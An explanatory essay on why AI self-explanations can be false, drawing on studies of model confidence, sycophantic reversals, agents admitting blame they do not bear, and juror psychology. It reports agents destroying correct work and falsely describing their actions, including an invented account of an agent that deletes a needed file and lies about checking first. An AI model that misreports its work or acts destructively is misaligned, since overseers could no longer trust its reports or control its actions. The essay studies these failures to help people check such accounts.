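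These scores come from reward models, and the effect on a particular chatbot will depend on the rest of its training. But the scores are consistent with a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues, cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, that models tend to favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

A model may therefore write a confident answer even if its internal state contains signs that the answer is wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, though only 57% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on its activations reached 0.805, so the network contained information about which answers were right that was mostly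 missing from the text.

Sometimes the uncertainty is visible only across several replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each reply alone looks like something the model knows, but the disagreement between them shows that it was guessing.

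### Teaching a model to hedge

If models hedge too little, developers could train them to hedge more. This would make the models' text more halting, but the hedges would be informative only if the models learned to put them on the claims they were more likely to get wrong.

Suppose a developer took the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected and added "I think" to a random 30% of the unhedged ones. The model would sound more modest, but its hedges would be a weaker sign of error. The share of answers with a hedge would rise from 17% to 42%. Hedges would appear in about 47% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones, and the chance that a hedged answer is wrong would fall from 64% to 50%. Unhedged answers would still be wrong 40% of the time, because the random hedges would remove the same proportion of right and wrong answers from that group.

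Cacioli's experiment shows the same thing with actual training. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli set a target confidence for each question based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. After training on these targets, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 on new questions. Cacioli then trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. Both copies were trained on the same number of low-confidence examples, but only the first was trained with low confidence matched to the questions the model tended to get wrong.

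The successful version was still badly calibrated. It nearly always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points. It was also Cacioli's second attempt. The first, which followed the preregistered plan, left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so the remaining targets were almost all high and the model learned to be confident about everything.

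Still, the right training signal can work. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that Eikema and colleagues also improved the match between hedges and uncertainty by fine-tuning. Fein and colleagues instead corrected reward models by removing the pattern in each model's activations that distinguished hedged from direct answers. Afterward, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would be rewarded for hedging selectively.

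Self-explanations are harder to train this way, because Cacioli's method needs an answer key. A developer can look up the answer to a trivia question, but usually has no record of what caused a model's action, and so can't tell which explanations should be hedged. Controlled experiments like Ferrara's are an exception, because the researcher made the changes that the model had to report. A developer who rewarded an ordinary agent for adding "I may be wrong about why I did this" would be teaching it to say those words whether or not its explanation was wrong.

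## Can the way a model is questioned produce a false account?

A question that asks a model to explain itself often contains a claim about what the model did. "Why did you ignore the warning?" assumes that there was a warning and that the model ignored it. If either assumption is false, an accurate answer has to correct it. Researchers have tested how often people and models correct false assumptions in the questions they are asked.

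### Annotators who explain the wrong choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators, who compare chatbot replies to supply data for reward models, would notice if someone swapped their choice. Johansson and colleagues had earlier done this with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and explained their choice. In four of these ten, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

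Participants challenged only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Their explanations of unchallenged swaps were about as long as their explanations of real choices and took about as long to write. One participant had picked a reply about how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

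Wu sorted the explanations by which reply they matched, mostly using language models as raters.

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |
| Matches the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

The 91% figure is not the share of explanations that were false, because the 69 that matched the original choice may be true accounts of it. The people who wrote them may have remembered their reasons and barely looked at the page. Only 42 explanations clearly gave reasons taken from a reply the person had rejected.

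Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, as Moore and Haggard suggested about the face experiments. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. The participants probably had weak preferences, too, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

### Telling a model it chose the other reply

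Wu then gave fifteen language models 200 such pairs. Each model chose a reply and explained why. If it had chosen Response B, Wu answered, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

In a pilot test, the model DeepSeek-V3 objected to a false remark 99 times out of 100. In the one exception, it had first recommended Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false remark, it wrote that Response A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and criticized Response B. Someone who read only the second explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

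The models could object by checking the claim against the explanation they had just written. In another version, Wu had them state their choice without giving reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time. The choice, a single letter, remained in the transcript, so DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the mistake by rereading it.

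Wu concludes that some models detect the false claim by matching text rather than monitoring themselves. That is sensible, since a person with written notes would check them too. But it means a model can correct a user about its earlier choice without privileged access to how it chose.

Open pressure worked much better than the calm false claim. In this condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but added, "I think Response A is much better. I think you should reconsider." The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two.

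A model that gives in here has changed its assessment, which is different from misreporting its original choice. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so a user's opinion is some reason to reconsider, but hardly enough to justify switching nine times in ten. The model's new reasons become a false account only if someone takes them as an explanation of its first choice. Wu's models included older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current models.

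### Admitting to faults they don't have

Models can also falsely admit to faults. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked three models about four hidden behaviors that nobody had trained them to have. They asked 40 questions about each behavior, and the table gives the share that produced a false admission.

| Behavior | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
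| Inventing academic citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Praising the work of certain users uncritically | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Cooney and colleagues count these admissions as false because the models were not trained in the behaviors. An ordinary model may still occasionally invent a citation, so a few could be partly true. The researchers asked about each behavior directly, which suggests that some models will admit to things without elaborate pressure.

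Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 more recent models in a situation closer to real work. Each model ran as an agent and had a correct, finished piece of work, either its own or someone else's. It then saw a false claim, in a message, document or log, that this work had caused a later problem. The agent's files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on systems it couldn't reach. The researchers considered it right to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

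Claude Sonnet 5 at least partly accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0% and Qwen3.5 9B in 68.7%. Another language model judged whether an agent had accepted blame, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked.

An agent in this position can't rule out that the accuser is right, so some doubt is reasonable. But it has no good evidence that its work caused the problem, so if it admits fault, it asserts a cause that nobody has established. Acting on such an admission can do harm. Agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs, depending on the model.

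Agents' statements about blame did not always match their actions. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs, more than twice as often as it accepted blame. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate for a website's problems. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed a certificate for encrypted connections and had no replacement, then removed the certificate anyway.

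Thirteen of the 14 models made less use of the available evidence to defend work they had just completed and verified than work they had inherited. But when Mao and colleagues gave two of the models a written rule to require new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work, the severity of their false admissions fell by about 57%. Instructions can therefore make the same model much more or less likely to confess.

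### Defending an answer and then dropping it

Models can seem both too sure of their answers and too quick to give them up. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and let it change its answer.

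In some runs the second prompt showed the model's first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". They could still measure the model's initial confidence from the probabilities it had given the two options. Researchers couldn't hide a person's first answer from them this way, because people remember what they have just answered.

When the prompt showed the model's first answer and contained no advice, the model never changed that answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high on average. When the researchers hid the answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it should not have made the model more confident.

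Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should fall to 63%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When the researchers hid the first answer, opposing advice shifted confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. A shift that large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice shifted confidence only slightly further than it should have. After opposing advice, the model abandoned its first answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

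In a further test, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with one it had not given. The task was to pick the even number from a pair, which the model always got right, and the planted answer was always wrong. The model still kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials, averaged over the different kinds of advice. Some of the models in Wu's experiment also went along with choices they hadn't made.

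These experiments concern factual answers, but explanations may behave similarly. If so, just having its first explanation in the transcript would make a model less likely to change it, yet a user's objection could make the model change it without any new evidence about what caused the action. A user who objected and got a different explanation would learn little about which one is true.

A model that gives in to pressure doesn't always keep the false answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that small models had answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted each model up to four times, the last time by appealing to an authority, until it adopted a particular false answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave in on 92.5% of its questions and Llama 3.2 3B on 95.8%. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, the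 DeepSeek model returned to the right answer all 62 times, but Llama only 24 times out of 300.

The two models faced different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. A more careful test used 46 of Llama's failures and kept the final question the same. Llama answered 16 correctly when given the whole conversation, and 42 when the researchers replaced the conversation with a neutral exchange.

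This resembles the distinction between suspects who confess only to comply and those who come to believe the accusation. The DeepSeek model's agreement looks like compliance, because it disappeared at the next question. Llama's looks more like belief, but it depended on the text of the conversation, and removing that text mostly undid it. The same treatment had no clear effect on the other models tested.

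### When a description changes the report

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether wording alone could change what models report about their state. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a different reason. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). They also had a tool that was described as clearing "elevated processing strain" but only returned a message. In control runs, they instead had a neutral tool for checking the system's status.

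| Model | Change in rating after the "relief" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The models chose when to use the tools. If they used them when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would tend to fall afterward anyway. The neutral tool provides a check on this. Ratings fell more after the relief tool than after the neutral one in all four models, though the difference wasn't significant for GPT-5.1. When Szeider kept the relief tool's description but made its message neutral, the ratings fell about as much, so the description was enough to produce the effect.

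The task was equally impossible throughout, but the models' internal states may have changed. Szeider compares this possibility to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be telling the truth. The ratings could likewise be accurate reports of a state that the description had altered.

The results of another version of the experiment are harder to explain as a placebo effect. Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to ignore any language about strain. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the tool, although no submission had succeeded. Opus never used the tool in this version, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

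Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi read their probes both before and after asking models to rate their own states. Where the later readings had a significant positive relationship with the ratings, they explained 13.6% of the variation, compared with 2% for the earlier readings. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the readings just as much as one about happiness. So even when a rating reflects an internal state, the question may have helped create that state.

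Small changes in a prompt's framing can change the words a model uses to describe itself. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), the descriptions that followed a neutral prompt all ended in words suggesting experience, such as "wondering" and "presence". A prompt stating that there was "just processing" led to mechanical words, such as "process", in 91% of cases.

Prompt length can also matter. Lederman and Mahowald found that models reported fewer injections into early layers when asked about another model, and first took this as evidence of direct access. They changed their interpretation when long prompts about the model itself had much the same effect.

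### Comparing a chat with an interrogation

Police interrogations produce false confessions partly by supplying the details, and a user's question to a model can also supply details for a false account. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes interviews in which human witnesses were asked about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Wu's request to explain what made Response A stronger similarly assumes that Response A was stronger.

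A model's answer often doesn't reveal that an idea came from the user. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), nine of eleven leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. But a reader can usually check who mentioned a detail first, because a chat transcript normally preserves the questions. By contrast, only one of the 66 false confessions that Garrett studied had a complete recording.

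Suspects and models can also both be under pressure to agree, but for different reasons. Suspects may confess because they are exhausted, frightened or desperate to leave. A model doesn't get tired over a long conversation, and it doesn't face prison. Szeider suggests that training on human preferences may instead teach models to give plausible reports at the expense of faithful ones. If agreement comes from training, even a short, friendly interview could still produce a false account. Most of Wu's models changed their answer after two polite sentences. Authority still makes a difference, since the agents in Mao and colleagues' experiment did the most damage when the accusation came from someone senior.

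Suspects and models can both give fluent false accounts, but a suspect depends more on the interrogator for details. Johnny Williams, who had few details to repeat, could add almost nothing to his admission. A model can produce the missing details from general knowledge, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it found new virtues in Response A. The detail in a model's admission may therefore be no evidence about either the event or the questioner.

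The form of a question can also make an account sound less halting. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) had a language model play a witness and asked copies of the same session different kinds of question. The simulated witness hedged more often when answering open questions than leading or high-pressure ones. Some of this is due to length, because answers to open questions were about 108 words longer than answers to high-pressure ones and had more room for a hedge. The model was also playing a role, not explaining itself. Still, an investigator's leading questions may remove some of the hesitation that would have been a warning.

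Unlike a suspect, a model may have a word-for-word record of what it did. This should make false claims about its actions easier to reject, and most of Wu's models did reject them. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted about half of the false claims while its own choice was still visible, and Mao and colleagues' agents sometimes cited evidence for their work and then damaged it. The record may also be wrong. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an automatic rewrite left plausible errors in an agent's notes, and the agent treated them as fact. The paper compares this to the misinformation effect in people.

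The biggest difference is that an investigator can restore a model's saved conversation to an earlier point and ask something else. Nobody could return Peter Reilly to the hours before the police told him he had failed a polygraph. As Shkolnikov pointed out about the secret-number game, the same model with the same transcript has the same internal state. The investigator can then compare answers to questions with opposite assumptions, repeating each question several times because the model's output is partly random.

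If a model gives equally good reasons for choosing A and for choosing B, neither set is evidence of why it chose as it did. If it explains only the choice it really made, it has rejected a false claim about what it chose, but its reasons may still be wrong. Crane could have given a fresh copy of the PocketOS agent the same log and asked why it had deleted the database on purpose. If it had confessed to sabotage, that would have been a strong reason to doubt the first confession.

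## Why do people believe fluent explanations?

Most people who ask a model for an explanation read it and decide whether to believe it without rewinding the conversation and asking again. They often have little but the text to go on. Jurors judge witnesses in much the same way, and psychologists have used mock trials to find out what persuades jurors.

### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

In 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave college students a short summary of a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses, one for the prosecution and one for the defense, disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. The witnesses also mentioned some groceries that the culprit had dropped. In one version, the defense witness recalled only "a few store items," and in another, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi."

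Bell reports in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* that the extra detail made no significant difference when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the groceries. In a version where she was asked and said she couldn't remember them, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defense witness had been vague, but only 6% if the defense witness had named the items.

Bell and Loftus called this effect trivial persuasion. The students thought the defense witness remembered the culprit's face better when the testimony was more detailed, so they seem to have treated memory for sweets as evidence of memory for faces. That inference may be backward. In a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, witnesses who identified the culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details than those who didn't, presumably because they had been looking at the culprit.

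The effect doesn't always appear. Bell reports that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty in four later studies, although judging honesty is different from judging memory. Even in the 1989 experiment, detail helped one witness only when the other had admitted a gap in memory. If readers treat models the same way, a model that admits it can't tell why it did something may look worse than one that gives a reason.

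### The better story

An account can also persuade people because its parts fit together. According to the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s, jurors build a narrative of what happened rather than adding up the evidence item by item. They fill the gaps with their own assumptions and choose the verdict that best fits the narrative.

According to Hastie and Pennington (1996) in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, jurors are more likely to accept a story and feel sure of it if it covers most of the evidence and is coherent. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself or the evidence the juror believes, resembles what usually happens, and has no missing parts. A story seems incomplete if it leaves out people's motives or relies on coincidence. Jurors are also more confident in a story if no rival story is equally coherent.

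*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) tested whether stories affect verdicts by playing 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial. Everyone heard the same 50 statements for the prosecution, then the same 50 for the defense. Only the order within each side varied. Each side's statements followed either the original events (story order) or the testimony at the trial (witness order). The table shows how many students voted guilty.

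| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The order of the statements alone could therefore move the share of guilty verdicts by 47 percentage points.

The results for confidence fit the theory less well. Two coherent stories should make jurors less sure, but students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. Perhaps the students found well-ordered evidence easier to follow and mistook that ease for a sign that they were right.

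A story can also affect what jurors think they heard. In another experiment, Pennington and Hastie asked mock jurors which sentences had been part of the trial evidence. People tended to recognize sentences from the story that matched their verdict, including some that the researchers had never presented.

A false account can be consistent and plausible, though it is sensible to expect a true one to be both. Hastie and Pennington conclude in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that these qualities sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. They acknowledge that a few jurors don't reason this way and that their research mostly covered criminal trials.

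A story also has to be reasonably good to help. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes research by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defense story than after hearing none.

The PocketOS confession is a good story by these standards. It accounts for the deletion, gives the agent a motive and leaves little unexplained. A model's faithful explanation that it rated a product review as negative because of the word "Tuesday" would be a bad one. It offers no sensible motive and resembles nothing in most readers' experience. When a model behaves strangely, readers who want a good story may reject the true explanation.

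### Listening for errors

Readers and listeners could correct for this if they were good at noticing signs of error. Witnesses' wrong statements tend to contain more pauses and hedges than their correct ones, but people make limited use of these signs.

Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, played witnesses' statements about a filmed crime to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. Each listener heard 100 short clips in Swedish, half of them correct. The researchers told listeners that the witnesses were sincere and asked them to judge from the voice, not the words, which statements were correct.

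The recordings contained usable cues: correct statements were louder and faster and had shorter pauses. But the researchers estimated that listeners were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 65% of the correct statements and 59% of the wrong ones. The Swedes, who could understand the words, did not do significantly better than the others. The clips averaged only about four seconds, so jurors who hear a whole testimony have more information to judge by.

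Telling people what to look for has helped only sometimes. In *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2021) gave people transcripts of testimony and told some of them about the hesitation cues. The instruction significantly improved their judgments in one of two experiments. Police detectives did no better than police students or members of the public. Relying entirely on the cues worked at least as well as people's own judgment, and sometimes much better, so other features of the testimony probably distracted readers.

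False memories may be even harder to recognize. *Do False Memories Look Real?* reports that observers did no better than chance at identifying detailed false memories of committing a crime or of other emotional events.

These failures may occur partly because people judge other people's memories by their own. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* explains that observers rely on how memorable something seems to them and on their beliefs about how memory works, either of which can be wrong for someone else. These intuitions are probably even less reliable for judging language models, which can write an invented reason as easily as a true one.

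Early confidence can also make a witness seem more credible later. Lewandowsky, in *The dark side of easy questions*, discusses experiments by Michael and Garry in which jurors were more confident in a witness who had started out sounding sure. The researchers changed only the order of the questions. Similarly, opening a model's explanation with facts copied from a log might make the unsupported claims that follow seem more reliable.

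### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They had 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The explanations were about the subject of each question, not the model's own workings, so this is indirect evidence about self-explanations.

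In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers compared these readers' confidence with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible responses. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
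|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore contained information about which answers were right that their explanations mostly failed to convey.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this overestimation may have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Readers who expected a model to perform as well as it usually does would have overestimated it even if the explanations had no effect on them.

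The second experiment, with 179 people, gives better evidence about wording because the researchers varied it. Each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Each was also long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of confidence in the answer (about nine words).

Longer explanations made readers more confident. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference versus no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements of confidence. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference, but doesn't measure its size. Longer explanations didn't make readers better at separating right answers from wrong ones.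 Their average AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favors no difference.

Readers also responded strongly to the hedges. But the researchers had assigned these without regard to the model's confidence, so trusting them didn't help. To estimate what would happen if the hedges were informative, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

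This result is promising, but the researchers simulated the matching by discarding data instead of showing explanations with matched wording to new readers. The matching also didn't improve readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most readers had no special knowledge of the subjects, and learning that a model is unsure of its answer doesn't reveal which other answer is right.

### Explanations of decisions

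*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-explanation because the model had to explain its own predictions. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class, or whether people earned more than a certain income. Then 320 participants each made 20 of these judgments themselves. All of them saw the model's prediction, and some also saw its explanation, which the researchers had asked it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

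The researchers predicted in advance that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. They found no significant effect (p = 0.44), and the type of explanation accounted for only about 0.9% of the variation in accuracy, leaving aside differences between the two tasks. The type of explanation also had no substantial effect on calibration, measured by how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy.

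The explanations did affect how often people followed the model (p = 0.03), but this effect was also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had no such advantage, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A plain, reasonable-sounding explanation may be more convincing than one that is obviously meant to persuade.

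Explanations led people to follow the model more often but didn't make them more accurate, even though the model was right about 70% of the time. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow wrong predictions too, by at least as much as right ones. This happened although participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied similar explanations but used language models as the readers, so their results are weak evidence about people. The results still matter for training because developers often use models to grade text. The explanations described another program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and made 2,730 judgments of them, based on 60 weeks of data.

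In one task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They were right 36% of the time when they saw only the forecast and the data behind it, and 39% when they also saw technical information about the forecast and a written explanation. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but their average confidence when wrong rose from 3.46 to 3.90.

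Most of this rise came from the technical information. With that alone, the judges' overall confidence was already 3.81, and adding the written explanation raised it only to 3.92, which was not a significant increase. More information made the judges surer of their wrong answers, but this comparison doesn't show that fluent prose had the same effect.

The researchers also gave some judges a placebo, an explanation written for a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence whatever its content. That may be right, but the increases are small, and the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

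The largest effect appeared when the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense. The judges were also slightly more likely to call forecasts from normal data reliable when they had an explanation (98% against 95%), so the explanations seem to have reassured them whether or not anything was wrong.

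### How training spreads fluency

Developers train models on human approval, so readers' preferences can also change what models write. If readers prefer fluent explanations, this training can make both true and false explanations more fluent, which makes fluency a worse guide to truth.

Suppose half of a model's explanations are true. At first, 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones are fluent. In each round of training, the model writes two drafts of every explanation that differ only in style. A reader approves a fluent draft if there is one, and the model learns to write like the approved drafts. After one round, an explanation is halting only if both drafts were, so the halting share falls from 20% to 4% (20% × 20%) for true explanations and from 50% to 25% for false ones.

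| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations that are fluent | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| False explanations that are fluent | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Fluent explanations that are true | 62% | 56% | 52% |
| Halting explanations that are true | 29% | 14% | 2% |
| AUROC of fluency | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

After two rounds, fluency is almost useless as a sign of truth, even though no reader chose a false explanation over a true one. Halting speech in an explanation is now a much stronger sign that it is false, but only about 3% of explanations are still halting, so most false ones no longer carry any warning.

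Readers also reward accuracy when they can check it, so training a model on their approval can make its explanations more truthful. But a model's claims about why it did something are harder to check than its claims about what it did, so readers will judge them more by their style.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models to earn human approval in reading comprehension and programming tasks. The training made evaluators, who had limited time, more likely to approve the models' answers, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

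Later studies have tested parts of this process. Fein and colleagues' reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, so programs that judge answers in place of human readers can also prefer fluency. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which models' deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

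In Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, the researchers only instructed the model to be extremely persuasive, and it responded with exaggerated language that readers didn't find especially convincing. That result doesn't rule out this worry, because training on approval would discourage such language and favor whatever readers did find convincing, which might be a calm, specific account with no obvious sign of persuasion. Lukassen and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who try to improve the quality of explanations may be making them more persuasive without meaning to.

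## How can a self-explanation be elicited and checked?

An explanation's style is weak evidence of whether it is true, so an investigator has to ask for the explanation without influencing it and then test its claims. For decades, psychologists have studied how to question witnesses, and some of their advice also applies to models.

### The cognitive interview

The best-known method for questioning witnesses is the cognitive interview, which Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene and report everything, even details that seem trivial. The interviewer may also ask for the events in a different order or from another person's point of view.

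*The cognitive interview* (1999), a meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that cognitive interviews increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect ones by 0.28. About 85% of details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from standard interviews. Suppose a standard interview produces 50 details, 9 of them wrong, and a cognitive interview produces 80, 12 of them wrong. The longer account is slightly more accurate, but it gives the police three more wrong details.

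An enhanced version of the cognitive interview produced more errors than the original. Horry et al. (2020) report that a written version, which witnesses complete on their own, also tends to elicit more details, both correct and incorrect. They note that a review by Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) found the same for the cognitive interview.

These techniques help people who have a memory to retrieve. Shaw and Porter's interviewer also asked people to return in their minds to the scene of a crime that never happened.

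It isn't clear what the techniques would do for a model. An agent can already reread its transcript, so it doesn't need help remembering its commands. Asking it to report everything would produce more text, but a model can invent details as easily as it copies them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the extra details would be as accurate as those from human witnesses.

### Questioning a model

Rules that stop an interviewer from contaminating an account are easier to apply to models than to people. One is to record the first account before anyone reacts to it. For an agent, this means saving its first reply. It also means saving the exact model version and the conversation and files as they stood before the incident, because nobody can rerun the incident without them.

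An investigator can ask open questions before specific ones. "What happened to the file, and what led up to it?" contains far fewer assumptions than "Why did you ignore the backup rule?", and some models accept the false assumptions in leading questions. Specific questions also stay in the transcript and can influence later answers. Asking each one in a fresh copy of the conversation avoids this.

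Police test suspects by withholding facts about the crime. This works less well with an AI agent, which can usually read the details of what it did in its own transcript. But investigators should still avoid telling the agent what they think the cause was. If the agent then gives the same cause, they at least know it wasn't repeating what they said.

The last rule is to keep a record of the questioning and publish it with the answer. The record should also include the agent's standing instructions, since an agent can quote them in its account, as the PocketOS agent did.

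### Checking an agent's story about a deleted file

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and keep it under 500 megabytes. The agent deletes `rates_2019.csv`, which the billing program needs. When someone asks what happened, the agent replies: "I removed the file because its name showed it was out of date. I first confirmed that nothing else used it."

The easiest check is to compare the agent's claims about its actions with the log. The log contains the deletion but no search for other uses of the file, so the agent's second sentence is false. The investigator should use the log that the software kept, because any notes the agent wrote are part of its own account. The log doesn't show why the agent deleted the file. The false claim about the search is a reason to be wary of the rest of the explanation, but the agent could still be right about the cause.

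Next, the investigator asks the question 20 times, restarting each time from the moment before it was first asked. The agent cites the date in the file's name in 17 replies and the file's size in three. These answers conflict, so some must be wrong or incomplete, but the majority isn't necessarily right. An old date is such an obvious reason to delete a file that a model might cite it whether or not it affected the decision.

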